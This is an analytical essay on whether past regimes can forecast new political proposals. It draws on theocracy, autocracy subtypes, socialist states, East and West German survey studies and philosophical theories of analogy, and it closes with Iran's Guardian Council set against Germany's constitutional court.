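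This is a good argument against using the word broadly. It has less force against Megoran's narrow use, because nobody who means "rule by clergy" would call Indonesia a theocracy. "Clerical oligarchy" is more precise than "theocracy", but it also groups governments together, so anyone forecasting from it would still need to ask what those governments have in common.

Potz thinks that theocracies do have important features in common. They select rulers in many ways, including elections, lotteries and the recognition of a reborn child, but believers see each procedure as a way for God to reveal his choice. The rulers also impose norms in the name of religion and punish those who break them. Potz argues that this can produce very tight control, in some cases totalitarian, even without violence. This is plausible because a believer who thinks that God's chosen ruler is wrong may be committing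 a sin, not just disagreeing about politics.

Potz's examples of control come from American religious communities such as the Shakers, who lived in celibate communes. These examples are limited evidence about states, which have armies and many subjects who never chose to join. They also show that a claim to divine authority can help dissenters. The Shakers called a prompting from God a "gift", and Potz cites an 1823 account of a typical quarrel in which an elder tries to discipline a boy and each claims a gift. After a mob killed Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, in 1844, several men claimed to be his rightful successor. One of them, James Strang, said an angel had ordained him, and he led his followers away to found a kingdom on an island in Lake Michigan.

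The effects on succession also depend on the procedure. Cardinals elect an experienced adult who can govern immediately, whereas Tibetan monks look for a small child, so somebody else must govern for most of two decades. In the nineteenth century, four Dalai Lamas in a row died aged twenty-one or younger, and regents held power for most of the century. Potz discusses one Tibetan case in which monks drew lots in front of a holy statue and then held another test, and he suspects that immediate political considerations decided the result. Belief in divine choice may well make the losers of a succession accept it more readily, but a forecaster can't infer from that belief how long a ruler will last or who will really be in charge.

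### Does it matter which kind of autocracy?

There have been too few theocracies to calculate reliable rates for each kind. Autocracies are far more numerous, so they allow a better test of whether subtypes under one label behave differently. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) recorded 280 autocratic regimes from 1946 to 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They counted a new regime whenever the group from which leaders could come changed, even if one dictatorship replaced another. Iran therefore has two regimes in the data, the Shah's monarchy and the clerical government that replaced it in 1979.

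One classification sorts most regimes by who controls policy, top appointments and the security forces. In a *personalist* regime, one person controls them. In a *military* regime, the leader has to take other officers into account, and in a *dominant-party* regime, a ruling party.

| | Personalist | Military | Dominant-party |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median length | 8 years (both types together) | 8 years (both types together) | Much longer, roughly 23 years |
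| Share of collapses that involved force | Over 80% | Under half | Over 60% |
| Leaders exiled, jailed or killed after losing office | 69% | Between the other two | 37% |
| Collapses followed by democracy, 1990–2010 | About half | The highest share of the three | About two in three |

The figure of 23 years for dominant-party regimes is approximate. It is the median length of an unbroken period without democracy in another data set, and Geddes and colleagues say that dominant-party regimes last about as long. The median for all 280 regimes is 14 years, which is a poor forecast for any of the three types because it is nearly twice the typical length of a military or personalist regime and well short of the typical length of a dominant-party one.

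The subtypes also differ in what follows them. Over the whole period since 1946, military regimes were the only one of these three types that gave way to democracy more often than to another autocracy. Personalist regimes did so least often, which may be partly because their rulers have more to lose. When a dominant-party regime became a democracy, 80 percent of the outgoing leaders escaped exile, prison and death, compared with 36 percent of personalist leaders. Personalist rulers therefore have good reason to fight on, and a violent end makes democracy less likely. Fewer than one in five forced collapses led to democracy, while nearly three-quarters of the others did. Geddes and colleagues warn that they did not control for other differences between these countries, so regime type may not cause the gap.

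Venn's warning about mixed classes applies here too, because the number of dominant-party regimes fell by about half at the end of the Cold War while personalist regimes became steadily more common.

Subtypes still leave a lot unexplained. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, the record since 1990 suggested a 67 percent chance of democracy in Tunisia and Egypt, which had been under party rule, and a 50 percent chance in Libya and Yemen, which had each been ruled by one man. Geddes and colleagues expected the violence of the uprisings to lower those odds. Only Tunisia had become a democracy when they wrote, and its president suspended parliament in 2021. They had also found Tunisia and Egypt hard to classify, because both dictators had taken so much power for themselves that their regimes were close to the line between party rule and personal rule. Other researchers draw the lines elsewhere.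 Geddes and colleagues classify Idi Amin's Uganda as personalist because he excluded most of the army from decisions. A rival data set classifies it as military because Amin was an officer, and that data set includes more than twice as many years of military rule in total.

We cannot tell from the data whether rule by clergy has an effect of its own. Geddes and colleagues do not classify theocracies separately, and their data include only one of the four governments in the earlier table, Iran.

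### Condemning a case by its label

A label can also affect how people feel about a proposal before they make any forecast. In 2012 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described what he called the noncentral fallacy. Someone points out that a thing belongs to a category whose typical members arouse a strong feeling, and invites the audience to feel the same about this thing, although it is not a typical member. *The Central Fallacy*, a later essay that builds on his, quotes his main example, in which someone opposes a statue of Martin Luther King because King was a criminal. King was a criminal, since he knowingly broke a law against peaceful protest. But people dislike criminals because they picture someone greedy who preys on the innocent, and that description does not fit King.

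Alexander noticed that the natural reply to such a label, denying that it applies, makes matters worse. King's admirers want to deny that he was a criminal, but then they have to argue about the definition of "criminal", and they will lose. The same thing happens when a critic calls Vatican City a theocracy to suggest that it must treat its people as the Taliban do. A Catholic who answers that it isn't really a theocracy has a weak case, since a priest holds all the power. It would be better to ask which of the things people fear about the Taliban also happen in Vatican City.

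Sometimes the answer to that question supports the critic. *Defending the Non Central Fallacy* points out that matching an argument to the pattern of a fallacy does not refute it unless one also shows that the argument loses its force when spelled out. If the critic's complaint is that the residents of Vatican City cannot vote their ruler out, it applies to the Vatican as fully as to Iran, however untypical the Vatican may be in other ways.

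*The Central Fallacy* describes the reverse trick, excusing a typical member of a category by pointing to a harmless, atypical one. Someone might say that clerical rule in a large country is nothing to worry about, because the Vatican is a theocracy and does no harm. Similarly, when people fear that advanced AI could make a dictatorship permanent, others sometimes reply that billions already live under dictators. The essay argues that present dictatorships are less durable, since revolutions often overthrow them. Geddes and colleagues' figures support the claim that individual regimes fall, half of them within 14 years. But more than half of those that fell gave way to another autocracy, so the people under them often waited much longer for any freedom.

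### Splitting until no evidence counts

People can also misuse a distrust of broad labels. An advocate of religious government could say that Iran had oil and powerful enemies, that Geneva belonged to the sixteenth century, that Tibet was poor and isolated, and that Vatican City is too small to count. All of this is true, but excluding every case for such reasons leaves no past theocracy to compare with the proposal.

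Even a few distinctions can create many classes of regime with no historical examples. Nine yes-or-no questions divide regimes into 512 possible classes. The dataset by Geddes and colleagues contains only 280 regimes, so at least 232 classes would be empty whichever questions were used. An advocate who can choose the questions can nearly always place a new proposal in an empty class.

Collier and Levitsky (2009), in *Conceptual Hierarchies in Comparative Research*, found hundreds of subtypes of democracy in the literature on new democracies, among them "illiberal", "managed" and "low-intensity" democracy. Many of these terms had a sound purpose. "Limited-suffrage democracy", for example, identifies the missing attribute and implies that the others are present. But writers gave the Colombia of 1958 to 1974 at least six such labels, including "restricted", "controlled" and "oligarchical" democracy,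 until the political scientist Bruce Bagley rejected them all and called it an authoritarian regime. Although Colombia's history was the same under either name, anyone counting how democracies fare would include it under the six labels and exclude it under Bagley's.

Sartori thought it better to divide too finely than too coarsely when collecting facts. That is sensible, because a researcher who has recorded military and personalist regimes separately can combine them later, but can't split a single category of "dictatorships" without going back to the cases. Forecasters have to stop dividing sooner, because narrow types contain too few cases to forecast from. The division between personalist and dominant-party regimes is useful because there are many of each and their records clearly differ. Monarchies are also a distinct type, but there were only 19, and Geddes and colleagues drew few conclusions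 about how they end.

A person who sets a past case aside should be able to say why its difference from the proposal would change the outcome, and should apply the same rule to cases that help the proposal. If Iran doesn't count because it has an army and millions of subjects, then the peaceful record of Vatican City, which has a ceremonial guard and a few hundred residents, is no evidence that a proposal for a large country would go well. Even if the advocate rejects both cases, the proposed state would still belong to broader classes on Sartori's ladder that include many past regimes, such as governments whose subjects cannot remove their rulers.

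## What does the record of socialist states show about a new socialist proposal?

People have used the word "socialism" for both Stalin's Soviet Union and Israeli farming communes of a few hundred people. Dictionaries usually define it as collective or government ownership of the means of production, which are the land, factories and equipment used to make things. The table compares five arrangements that people have called socialist.

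| | Who owns firms | What decides production | Competitive elections | Freedom to leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-party states, such as the Soviet Union and East Germany | Mostly the state | A central plan | No | Usually very limited |
| Yugoslavia from the mid-1960s | "Society", with elected workers' councils in charge | Mostly markets, with party influence over credit and appointments | No | Yes, for most people |
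| Elected socialist governments, such as Chile's in 1970 and Venezuela's from 1999 | A mixture of state and private owners | Markets, often with price controls | Yes at first, though Venezuela's later ceased to be fair | Yes |
| Nordic social democracy | Mostly private owners | Markets, with high taxes and large public services | Yes | Yes |
| The traditional kibbutz | All the members together | Members' meetings inside, markets outside | Yes, within the kibbutz and in Israel | Yes |

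People disagree about whether the Nordic countries count as socialist. Niemietz (2019), in *Socialism*, a book from a free-market think tank in London, excludes them, arguing that they tax and spend heavily but otherwise run fairly liberal market economies. He cites an index of economic freedom in which Denmark, Finland and Sweden score above the United States on everything except the size of government.

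That is a reasonable use of the dictionary definition, but anyone who adopts it must apply it to proposals as well as past cases. If Denmark is not socialist because private owners run its firms, then a plan to give Americans Danish taxes and Danish health care is not socialist either, and the Soviet record is little evidence of how it would turn out. The resolution against socialism "in all its forms" lets a critic use a narrow meaning when counting past failures and a wide one when choosing which proposals to oppose. Niemietz mostly avoids this. He accepts that capping bus fares or nationalising the railways would not turn Britain into North Korea.

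### The argument from failure

Niemietz names 26 countries that tried to build a socialist society, and he judges that every attempt failed to some degree and eventually became authoritarian. The countries had little else in common. Czechoslovakia was industrial when the Communists took over, and Laos was a country of rice farmers.

A new socialist who promises democracy is making a promise that earlier socialists also made. The founders of socialist states did not set out to build police states. A "soviet" was originally a council that factory workers elected, and in theory all power in the Soviet Union came from such councils. In 1921 Stalin himself criticised Trotsky for wanting to use military methods on workers, and called for persuasion and proletarian democracy.

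Niemietz also explains why the promise keeps failing. A plan for a whole economy contains thousands of trade-offs that voters cannot debate one by one, so experts and officials have to settle them. Because the parts of the plan depend on each other, officials can't let individual factories make their own decisions. East German workers elected works councils after the war, but the councils followed the interests of their own firms, and the authorities abolished them in 1948. People who move house or emigrate also disrupt the plan. The Soviet government introduced internal passports during its first Five-Year Plan, and Niemietz regards the Berlin Wall as a consistent application of socialism rather than a betrayal of it. The state also becomes the main employer, landlord and supplier, which gives its rulers far more power over each citizen than any company has. When goods run short, the rulers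 look for saboteurs. After the Soviet famine of the early 1930s, officials shot vets for supposedly killing livestock and arrested meteorologists for falsifying forecasts.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai, who lived under such a system for decades, put the causes in a different order. In *The Socialist System* (1992), he started from the undivided power of a Marxist-Leninist party. The party takes most property into state ownership because it is ideologically committed to doing so and because private owners would be independent of it. State ownership leads officials to run the economy in place of markets, which produces behavior typical of these economies, such as managers bargaining over their targets and firms expecting the state to cover their losses. Kornai used this chain to explain why countries as different as Albania and Vietnam developed such similar systems.

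Kornai and Niemietz agree about the Soviet Union, but their accounts have different implications for a new proposal. On Kornai's account, the rest of the system grows out of one-party power, so a country that keeps competitive elections lacks the first cause. Niemietz, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, thinks planning concentrates power whoever starts it, so an elected government that took over the economy would face the same danger.

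### "Not real socialism"

Many socialists answer that none of the 26 countries was really socialist. Niemietz thinks this answer nearly always comes too late. By his account, Western supporters first praise each experiment while it seems to succeed, then make excuses for it and attack its critics' motives, and finally decide that it was never socialist. In 1933 Sidney Webb, a co-founder of the London School of Economics, described the Soviet Union as a democracy of almost ceaseless public meetings, and wrote that Stalin was merely a party secretary who gave no orders with the force of law. Few socialists who admired the country at the time doubted that it was socialist.

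A better reply is that the past regimes were socialist in some sense but failed because of features the new proposal lacks.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave part of this reply in *Why Not Socialism?* (2009). He imagined a camping trip on which friends share their equipment and work without keeping accounts, and he argued that most people would prefer to camp that way. He thought the main obstacle to running a whole society like this was that nobody knows how to design a system that makes use of people's willingness to share, as prices and profit make use of their selfishness. He admitted that attempts had so far failed but said this was no reason to give up. His argument defends socialism as an ideal but gives no reason to expect the next attempt to go better. A reviewer for the Independent Institute, an American free-market think tank, complained that the book does not even mention the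 collapse of the Soviet Union.

In *Is Socialism Viable?*, an article published by the Mises Institute, Scott Sehon, a philosopher at Bowdoin College and author of *Socialism: A Logical Introduction* (2024), treats socialism as a matter of degree along two axes. These are how far people collectively own and control the means of production, and how equally they share resources. He wants the United States to move much further along both, but not to complete democratic control of the economy or complete equality. The Soviet Union was close to the far end of the first axis, and its record does not necessarily show what happens in the middle, just as a very high dose of a drug may kill patients whom a moderate dose would help.

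Bryan Caplan, an economist who debated Sehon, objects to the second axis in *Response to Sehon on Socialism*. Sehon says that collective ownership with wildly unequal distribution would not count as socialism on any conception he knows of. Caplan answers that every actual socialist dictatorship has had this combination, since official inequality figures leave out luxuries such as Kim Jong Un's palaces. If Caplan is right about the palaces, a definition that requires equality would remove the worst cases from the record without explaining them. Sehon can avoid this problem by setting the definition aside and showing which institutions in his proposal would have stopped a ruler from building palaces.

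### Telling a fair distinction from an excuse

Three questions help to separate a fair distinction from an excuse.

A distinction between a new socialist proposal and a failed regime is more convincing if someone drew it before the outcome was known. In 1918 the Marxist Rosa Luxemburg criticised the Bolsheviks for closing the elected assembly and restricting the press, and warned that public life would die and leave officials in charge. A socialist who rejects one-party rule today can point to her criticism. Someone who admired Venezuela as socialist in 2007 but decided in 2017 that it had never been socialist has a much weaker case. A distinction drawn afterwards can still be correct, just as engineers often find a bridge's flaw only after it collapses. But any two countries differ in many ways, so a person who already knows which one failed can always find a difference to blame.

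In a post at Econlib, Caplan concedes that the best socialists spoke out at once and that nobody should judge a view by its typical supporters. He adds that these socialists should greet each new socialist experiment with dread, because they know what happened to earlier ones. That seems fair, at least for experiments that repeat the features they warned about.

*Does the new proposal change what caused the earlier outcomes?* Niemietz finds that articles by Noam Chomsky, Owen Jones, Elizabeth Bruenig and others describe aims, such as workers controlling production, but hardly any institutions. The Soviet founders shared those aims, so the aims alone cannot prevent the same outcomes. A rule that lets voters dismiss the government might. Nathan Robinson, the editor of *Current Affairs*, comes closer than the rest by naming a cause: he says labour camps become possible only where people hold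 an ideology, like Leninism, that justifies them. This claim can at least be checked against the record. Venezuela's rulers were not orthodox Leninists and did not build a Gulag, but they jailed opponents and stopped holding fair elections, so a country that avoids Leninism can still lose its democracy.

*Does the speaker treat the failures of capitalism in the same way?* General Augusto Pinochet seized power in Chile in 1973, and his government killed or forcibly disappeared about 3,000 people while it privatised firms and lifted price controls. Defenders of markets usually blame the army for the killings, not the market reforms. They may well be right, but anyone who accepts this should also ask how much of the Soviet terror came from the way the Bolsheviks took and kept power. A socialist who blames capitalism for everything that happened under Pinochet can't consistently say the Gulag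 had nothing to do with socialism.

### Three possible causes of repression

To answer the second question, we need some idea of what caused the repression. People have proposed three main causes, and we can roughly check each against the record.

The first is that an armed party seized power. By a rough count, guerrillas, revolutionaries, soldiers or the occupying Soviet army brought 23 of Niemietz's 26 governments to power. This is a serious rival to socialism as an explanation, because Geddes and colleagues' figures on forced collapses suggest that people who take power by force seldom give it up to voters, whatever they believe about property.

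Armed seizure cannot be the whole explanation, since the other three countries lost their democracies or never developed them:

- In Czechoslovakia, the Communists came first in a competitive election in 1946 with 38 percent of the vote. They took full control two years later with the help of the police and an armed workers' militia.
- In Tanzania, Julius Nyerere's party won elections before independence and came to power peacefully. It made the country a one-party state in 1965, two years before it adopted its socialist programme. Malawi, whose ruler was firmly anti-communist, became a one-party state at about the same time.
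- In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez won a fair election in 1998, and he and his successor took over the courts and the electoral authority while most people still worked for private employers.

Venezuela is the only clear case of voters choosing socialists and gradually losing the power to remove them. How often this happens is hard to judge, because Niemietz counts attempts to build a socialist society, and a government that loses an election seldom gets far enough to be counted. Britain's Labour government took about a fifth of the economy into public ownership after 1945 and left office when it lost the 1951 election. In Chile, Salvador Allende's elected government nationalised copper mines and banks, but Pinochet's coup ended it after three years, so we can't know whether Allende would have accepted defeat at the next election.

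The second proposed cause is the state's position as almost the only employer. Niemietz points out that Hayek and Trotsky, despite their opposing politics, both thought a state that runs the economy holds exceptional power. In the Soviet Union, though, repression began before the state was the main employer. The Bolsheviks founded their secret police in December 1917 and closed the elected assembly the next month, when most Russians were peasants who farmed for themselves. In the 1920s the government allowed private trade again but not rival parties. This sequence fits Kornai's chain better than Hayek's. Poland's Communists also left most farmland in private hands and still ruled until 1989.

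Control over jobs probably made these dictatorships harder to resist, even where it didn't create them. After the Soviet invasion of 1968, the Czechoslovak authorities drove many critics out of their professions, and some scholars ended up stoking boilers or washing windows. A weaker version of this happened in Venezuela, where the names of people who had petitioned for a vote to remove Chávez circulated in government offices, and many of the signers said they lost public jobs.

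The record includes no country where the state employed nearly everyone and voters could still remove the government. Hayek's prediction about that combination is therefore largely untested. The nearest case may be Britain during the Second World War, when the government directed labour and rationed food. Britain held an election in 1945, and Winston Churchill lost. But people expected those controls to end, and most firms were still privately owned.

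The third proposed cause is war or siege. Socialists used to blame civil war and foreign hostility for Soviet repression. These surely made the early years harsher, but they do not explain why the repression lasted. According to a history that Niemietz cites, the Soviet Union had more than 350 camps with around 70,000 prisoners in October 1923, when the civil war was largely over. The forced collectivisation of farms, the famine of 1932–33 and the mass executions of 1937–38 all happened when the country was not fighting a major war. Finland shows that a country can recover quickly from a brutal civil war. About 12,000 defeated socialists died in Finnish prison camps in 1918, but Finland held a parliamentary election the following year and the Social Democrats won the most seats.

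These causes also reinforced each other. The Bolsheviks' seizure of power helped start the civil war, which gave them reasons to take over factories and ban other parties. Because so few countries had one cause without the others, nobody can say precisely how much each one contributed.

### East and West Germany

Comparing two halves of one country should give better evidence, because the halves share a language and most of their history. From 1949 to 1990, East Germany was a one-party state with a planned economy, while West Germany was a democracy with a market economy. Many economists have used the division to measure how living under communism affects people.

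Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, used answers to the same questions from a large household survey in eastern and western Germany. In 1997 and 2002, respondents said who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care, on a scale from "only the state" to "only private forces". About 7,000 answers came from people who had lived in the East before reunification and 11,400 from people who had lived in the West. The economists compared people of similar age, education, occupation and income, and relied on the assumption that the two populations had been alike before 1945.

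East Germans were more likely than West Germans to want the state to take responsibility, and the difference was largest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. In 1997 the gap was roughly 15 to 18 percentage points, depending on the question, and by 2002 it had narrowed. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that if the gap kept narrowing at the same rate, it would nearly vanish in 20 to 40 years. They attributed about two-thirds of the change to individuals changing their minds and the rest to younger generations replacing older ones.

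Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, challenged the assumption that the two populations had been alike. The border did not fall at random where the armies stopped. The Allies agreed on it in 1944, and it followed the old boundaries of German states and provinces. Using records for 854 counties, they found that the future East and West already differed in the 1920s:

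| | Future West | Future East |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blue-collar share of the workforce, 1925 | 35.6% | 47.4% |
| Communist vote, December 1924 | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| Vote for all left-wing parties, December 1924 | 25.4% | 40.6% |
| Protestant share of the population, 1925 | 49% | 91% |

Comparing only places near the border does not remove the problem. Among the 59 counties that touched the border, the blue-collar share was 7.3 points higher on the eastern side. About a fifth of the East's population then moved west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. The people who left were better educated than the average West German and more likely to be self-employed or in white-collar jobs. They also probably liked communism less than those who stayed. Some of the gap in attitudes that economists measured in the 1990s may therefore have existed before East Germany did, or may have arisen because of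 who left.

Becker and colleagues still conclude that communism had an effect. It is hard to explain why attitudes converged after reunification if the difference already existed before communism, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln gave the same answer to the worry about migration. That answer is now somewhat weaker, because the 2017 survey found that the gap had barely narrowed since 2002 on most questions. Parents may be passing their views on to their children, but a prewar difference could also last in this way. Becker and colleagues have more confidence in a study of East German pupils who started school a year apart because their birthdays fell on either side of a cut-off date. An extra year of socialist schooling made pupils less likely to get a college degree. Old regional differences can't explain that, since all the pupils came from the East.

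Early differences between East and West Germany are not enough to explain the economic gap between them. Income per head was similar in the two areas before the war, but by the time East Germany collapsed, its output per head was less than half of West Germany's. The East did start at a disadvantage. It paid 1,065 Reichsmarks per person in reparations, against 23 in the West, and in 1948 its industrial capital was 69 percent of the 1936 level. But after forty years, lost machinery seems unlikely to account for most of the gap.

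The Soviet occupation introduced one-party rule, state ownership and central planning in East Germany together. Comparing East and West Germany therefore measures their combined effects and cannot show whether one would have led to another, so it cannot show how likely socialism is to produce dictatorship.

The Independent Institute's reviewer wanted Cohen to compare North Korea with South Korea and China with Taiwan. Those comparisons are more informative about repression, but the contrast is less simple because South Korea and Taiwan were also dictatorships in 1970. Their market economies clearly didn't protect their citizens from dictatorship, but their dictatorships proved easier to end. Both became democracies from the late 1980s, while North Korea and China did not.

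### Worker-owned firms with markets, elections and free exit

A new socialist proposal might call for workers to own the firms they work in, firms to compete in markets, voters to be able to remove the government, and everyone to be free to emigrate. Its supporters would say that the Soviet record does not apply to it.

The distinction predates the Russian revolution by more than sixty years. In the 1850s, John Stuart Mill hoped that workers would come to own their firms and elect their managers, and he defended competition between such firms against other socialists.

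It also changes the mechanisms. Competitive elections remove the first link in Kornai's chain, as long as they last. A critic fired by one firm can look for work at another. With no central plan, the government has no reason to tie workers to their jobs or keep them in the country. The conflict that ended East Germany's works councils does not arise either, because firms in a market are supposed to follow their own interests. Niemietz's explanation of why those councils failed gives some support to a socialism without a plan.

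Depending on its details, a new proposal could bring back two of the mechanisms. Worker-owned firms need money to invest, and if a single state bank supplies it, ministers could deny funds to a firm that employs their critics. The transfer of ownership is also dangerous, because some owners will resist giving up their companies and some will try to move their money abroad. A government that buys firms out over thirty years needs much less force than one that takes them in a month. A proposal that doesn't say which it intends leaves out the stage at which many past socialists turned to violence.

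Supporters also have to treat the evidence evenly. They often cite Mondragon, a group of cooperatives in Spain that employs tens of thousands of people. It is good evidence that worker-owned firms can be large and last for decades. Kibbutzim could not provide that evidence because few have more than a thousand members. But Mondragon, like the kibbutz, operates inside a mostly capitalist economy. If supporters count it, they should also count Yugoslavia, where a whole country had worker-managed firms, markets and fairly free exit. Yugoslavia was less repressive than the Soviet Union, but its rulers still jailed critics and never allowed a competitive national election, so those three features did not produce democracy. Yugoslavia never had the fourth feature, competitive elections, so its record doesn't show whether they would survive alongside the other three.

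The proposal passes the test, so a critic cannot simply assign it the Soviet rate of dictatorship. But no country has tried the whole combination, so supporters can't claim a good record for it either. Venezuela is probably the most useful warning, because it also began with fair elections, markets and open borders. Its elected leaders gained control of the courts, the electoral authority and the oil money. A proposal for worker-owned firms does not by itself determine who would control any of these.

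## What makes a past case relevant to a proposal?

Counting the features a past regime shares with a proposal cannot show whether the regime is a good guide to it, because any two things share indefinitely many features. Like the Soviet Union, a proposed federation of worker-owned firms would have a currency, a capital city, more than one million inhabitants, more than two million inhabitants, and so on. The philosopher Quine (1969) considered defining similarity by the number of properties two things share, but objected that any two things are both members of any number of sets, so someone must first decide which sets count as properties. A critic of the proposal can always add more similarities to the list, and a supporter can always add more differences.

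### Connections within a case

In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse suggested a better way to lay out a comparison, with the source case in one column and the target in another. Each row shows how the two cases are similar or different, and each column shows how the features of one case are related, usually as cause and effect. The table below uses this layout to compare Iran, where a Guardian Council can veto laws, with an invented proposal for a council of experts with a veto over legislation.

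| | Iran | Proposed council |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive analogy (known similarity) | An unelected body can block laws | An unelected body can block laws |
| Negative analogy (known difference) | Its members are clerics and lawyers | Its members are scientists, economists and lawyers |
| Neutral analogy (not known either way) | It decides who may stand for election | The proposal doesn't say |
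| Outcome | Voters cannot remove the most powerful official | ? |

The terms "positive" and "negative" analogy come from Keynes. People who argue about regimes usually read across such a table, with one side pointing to the first row and the other to the second. But the entry in the bottom right-hand corner depends on what caused the outcome in the Iranian column. The third row, the neutral analogy, is also unusually important for an untried system. A physicist can sometimes fill it in by experiment, whereas much of a political proposal is undecided, and its authors can settle some of it by writing another clause.

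Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, quotes Hesse's example of an argument from human beings on Earth to human beings on the moon. Hesse says the argument would be stronger for Venus, which is more like the Earth, but that a difference which tends to prevent human life makes such an argument weak or invalid. Venus is nearly the size of the Earth, but its surface is hot enough to melt lead, so the argument fails there despite the similarity.

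Hesse required the shared features to be causally connected to the outcome in the source case. She also ruled out an argument if the target was known to lack something essential to that connection. For example, physicists once treated heat as a fluid, but on her account the comparison became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry finds these requirements too strict. Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because lightning resembled laboratory electricity in twelve other respects, including its colour, crooked path and smell. He knew of no causal link between those twelve features and attraction to metal points, but his prediction was correct. Franklin also called for an experiment to test it, however. A constitution is much harder to test, so it seems reasonable to require more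 of a political analogy than of his.

The philosopher Paul Bartha kept much of Hesse's approach but loosened it. His 2010 book sets two conditions. First, the source case must show a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome, which he calls *prior association*. Second, there must be no known obstacle to the same connection in the target, which he calls *potential for generalization*. A strong statistical pattern can be enough for prior association, which doesn't require a causal connection. Geddes and colleagues' figures on how autocracies end could therefore meet this condition, even though they don't establish causes.

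Once someone has stated the connection, we can identify the *relevant differences*, which are those that would weaken or break the mechanism behind the outcome. Iran's council meets in Tehran and the proposed one would not. That difference doesn't affect whether voters can remove their rulers, but a difference in who appoints the members might.

Shared features can count against a conclusion. In 1993 the planetary scientist Chris McKay noted that microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold works against life, so the ancient planet is the better candidate despite being less similar. Venezuela had a lively free press when Chávez took office, but the press was an obstacle to the dictatorship that followed. If a proposal also keeps a free press,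 that resemblance is no reason to expect another dictatorship.

### Relations, and facts about the subject

*Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) also gives relations more weight than surface features. It argues that people understand an analogy by carrying over relations between things and mostly leaving out their individual attributes. A battery is like a reservoir because each stores energy and releases it to power something else. Pointing out that both tend to be cylindrical would not strengthen the comparison. The paper adds that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system. When they compare an atom to the solar system, they carry over the fact that the sun is heavier than the planets, which helps explain why the planets orbit it, and ignore the fact that the sun is hotter.

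In a comparison of regimes, clerical dress is an attribute. If a ruler picks the people who decide who may challenge that ruler, that is a system of relations, and it could exist among clerics, generals or economics professors.

Gentner's rules depend only on the structure of the knowledge, not its subject. This is a weakness when judging whether a conclusion is true. A commentator can match the Roman Senate to Congress, Caesar to a president and the crossing of the Rubicon to a disputed election. The parallel will contain many relations whether or not it predicts anything. The Antarctic example exposes the same weakness in the theory, because the closer match supports the worse inference.

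Norton thinks that no refinement of such rules will succeed, because facts about the particular subject justify each inference. His simplest example is Galileo, who saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. The points grew and joined the bright part, much as sunlight on Earth reaches mountain peaks before it reaches the plains. Galileo concluded that the moon has mountains and calculated that some were about four miles high. On Norton's account, the inference was justified because straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows in both places. Galileo could equally have used the example of a person's head turning towards a lantern, where the tip of the nose lights up first.

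If Norton is right, Iran only illustrates a more general fact, perhaps that officials protect whoever can reappoint them. A critic who could establish that fact and show that it applies to the proposed council would hardly need to mention Iran.

Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, agrees that there is no universal rule, but replies that people often argue by analogy before they know the general fact, and that the analogy helps them look for it. Some nineteenth-century physicists compared the light given off by hydrogen to the notes of a tuning fork, so they searched for whole-number ratios between the light's frequencies, though they had no independent reason to think that atoms behave like tuning forks. Their search was reasonable even though the idea failed.

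Most political arguments seem closer to the tuning fork example than to the mountains of the moon example, because nobody has a well-tested law of how constitutional councils behave. A past case that meets both of Bartha's conditions can therefore show that a danger deserves to be taken seriously, but not how likely it is.

### A test in five steps

These ideas can be turned into a procedure for deciding whether a past case bears on a proposal:

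1. Name the outcome. "It ended badly" is too vague, because different bad endings have different causes.
2. State the mechanism that produced the outcome in the source case.
3. List the conditions that the mechanism needs.
4. Check whether each condition is present in the target, absent from it, or undecided.
5. Look for past cases in which one of the conditions was absent, and see whether the outcome happened anyway.

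The last step is needed because a clever person can invent a mechanism for almost anything. If the outcome still occurs without a supposed condition, then the mechanism does not need that condition, or a different mechanism was at work. (How to collect such cases fairly is a separate problem.)

### A council that can block laws

Suppose the proposed council could strike down any law it judged harmful to future generations. A critic says Iran already has such a council and calls the proposal a theocracy of experts. A supporter answers that Germany has one too, since sixteen unelected judges on its Federal Constitutional Court can strike down laws, and German elections carry on as before.

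The rules of the two bodies differ a great deal:

| | Iran's Guardian Council | Germany's Federal Constitutional Court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appointment | The Supreme Leader appoints six clerics. Parliament elects six lawyers from a list drawn up by the head of the judiciary, whom the Leader appoints | Each chamber of parliament elects eight judges, by a two-thirds majority |
| Term | Six years, renewable | Twelve years or until age 68, not renewable |
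| Power to bar candidates | Approves or rejects candidates for president, parliament and the assembly that picks the Leader | Does not screen candidates, but can ban a party at the request of the government or either chamber |
| Means of overruling | A body whose members the Leader appoints can side with parliament. Constitutional amendments need the Leader's approval | Two-thirds of both chambers can amend the constitution, except for its core principles |

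The critic's real worry is presumably that voters would lose the power to remove their rulers. In Iran, the Leader appoints half of the Guardian Council and, through the head of the judiciary, controls who can be nominated for the rest. The council screens candidates for the Assembly of Experts, the elected body of clerics that chooses the Leader and can dismiss him. The Leader's appointees therefore decide who may join the only body that could remove him. In January 2024 the council barred Hassan Rouhani, a former president who had sat in the Assembly for more than twenty years, from running again.

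The council also screens candidates for president, and it approved six of the 80 people who registered in 2024. A reformist won, so Iranians still had some choice, but only among approved candidates and for an office below the Leader's.

This mechanism seems to work only if the council can keep challengers off the ballot, its members owe their seats to the people those challengers threaten, and nobody outside that group can overrule it. Renewable terms probably help, because a member who causes trouble can be dropped after six years.

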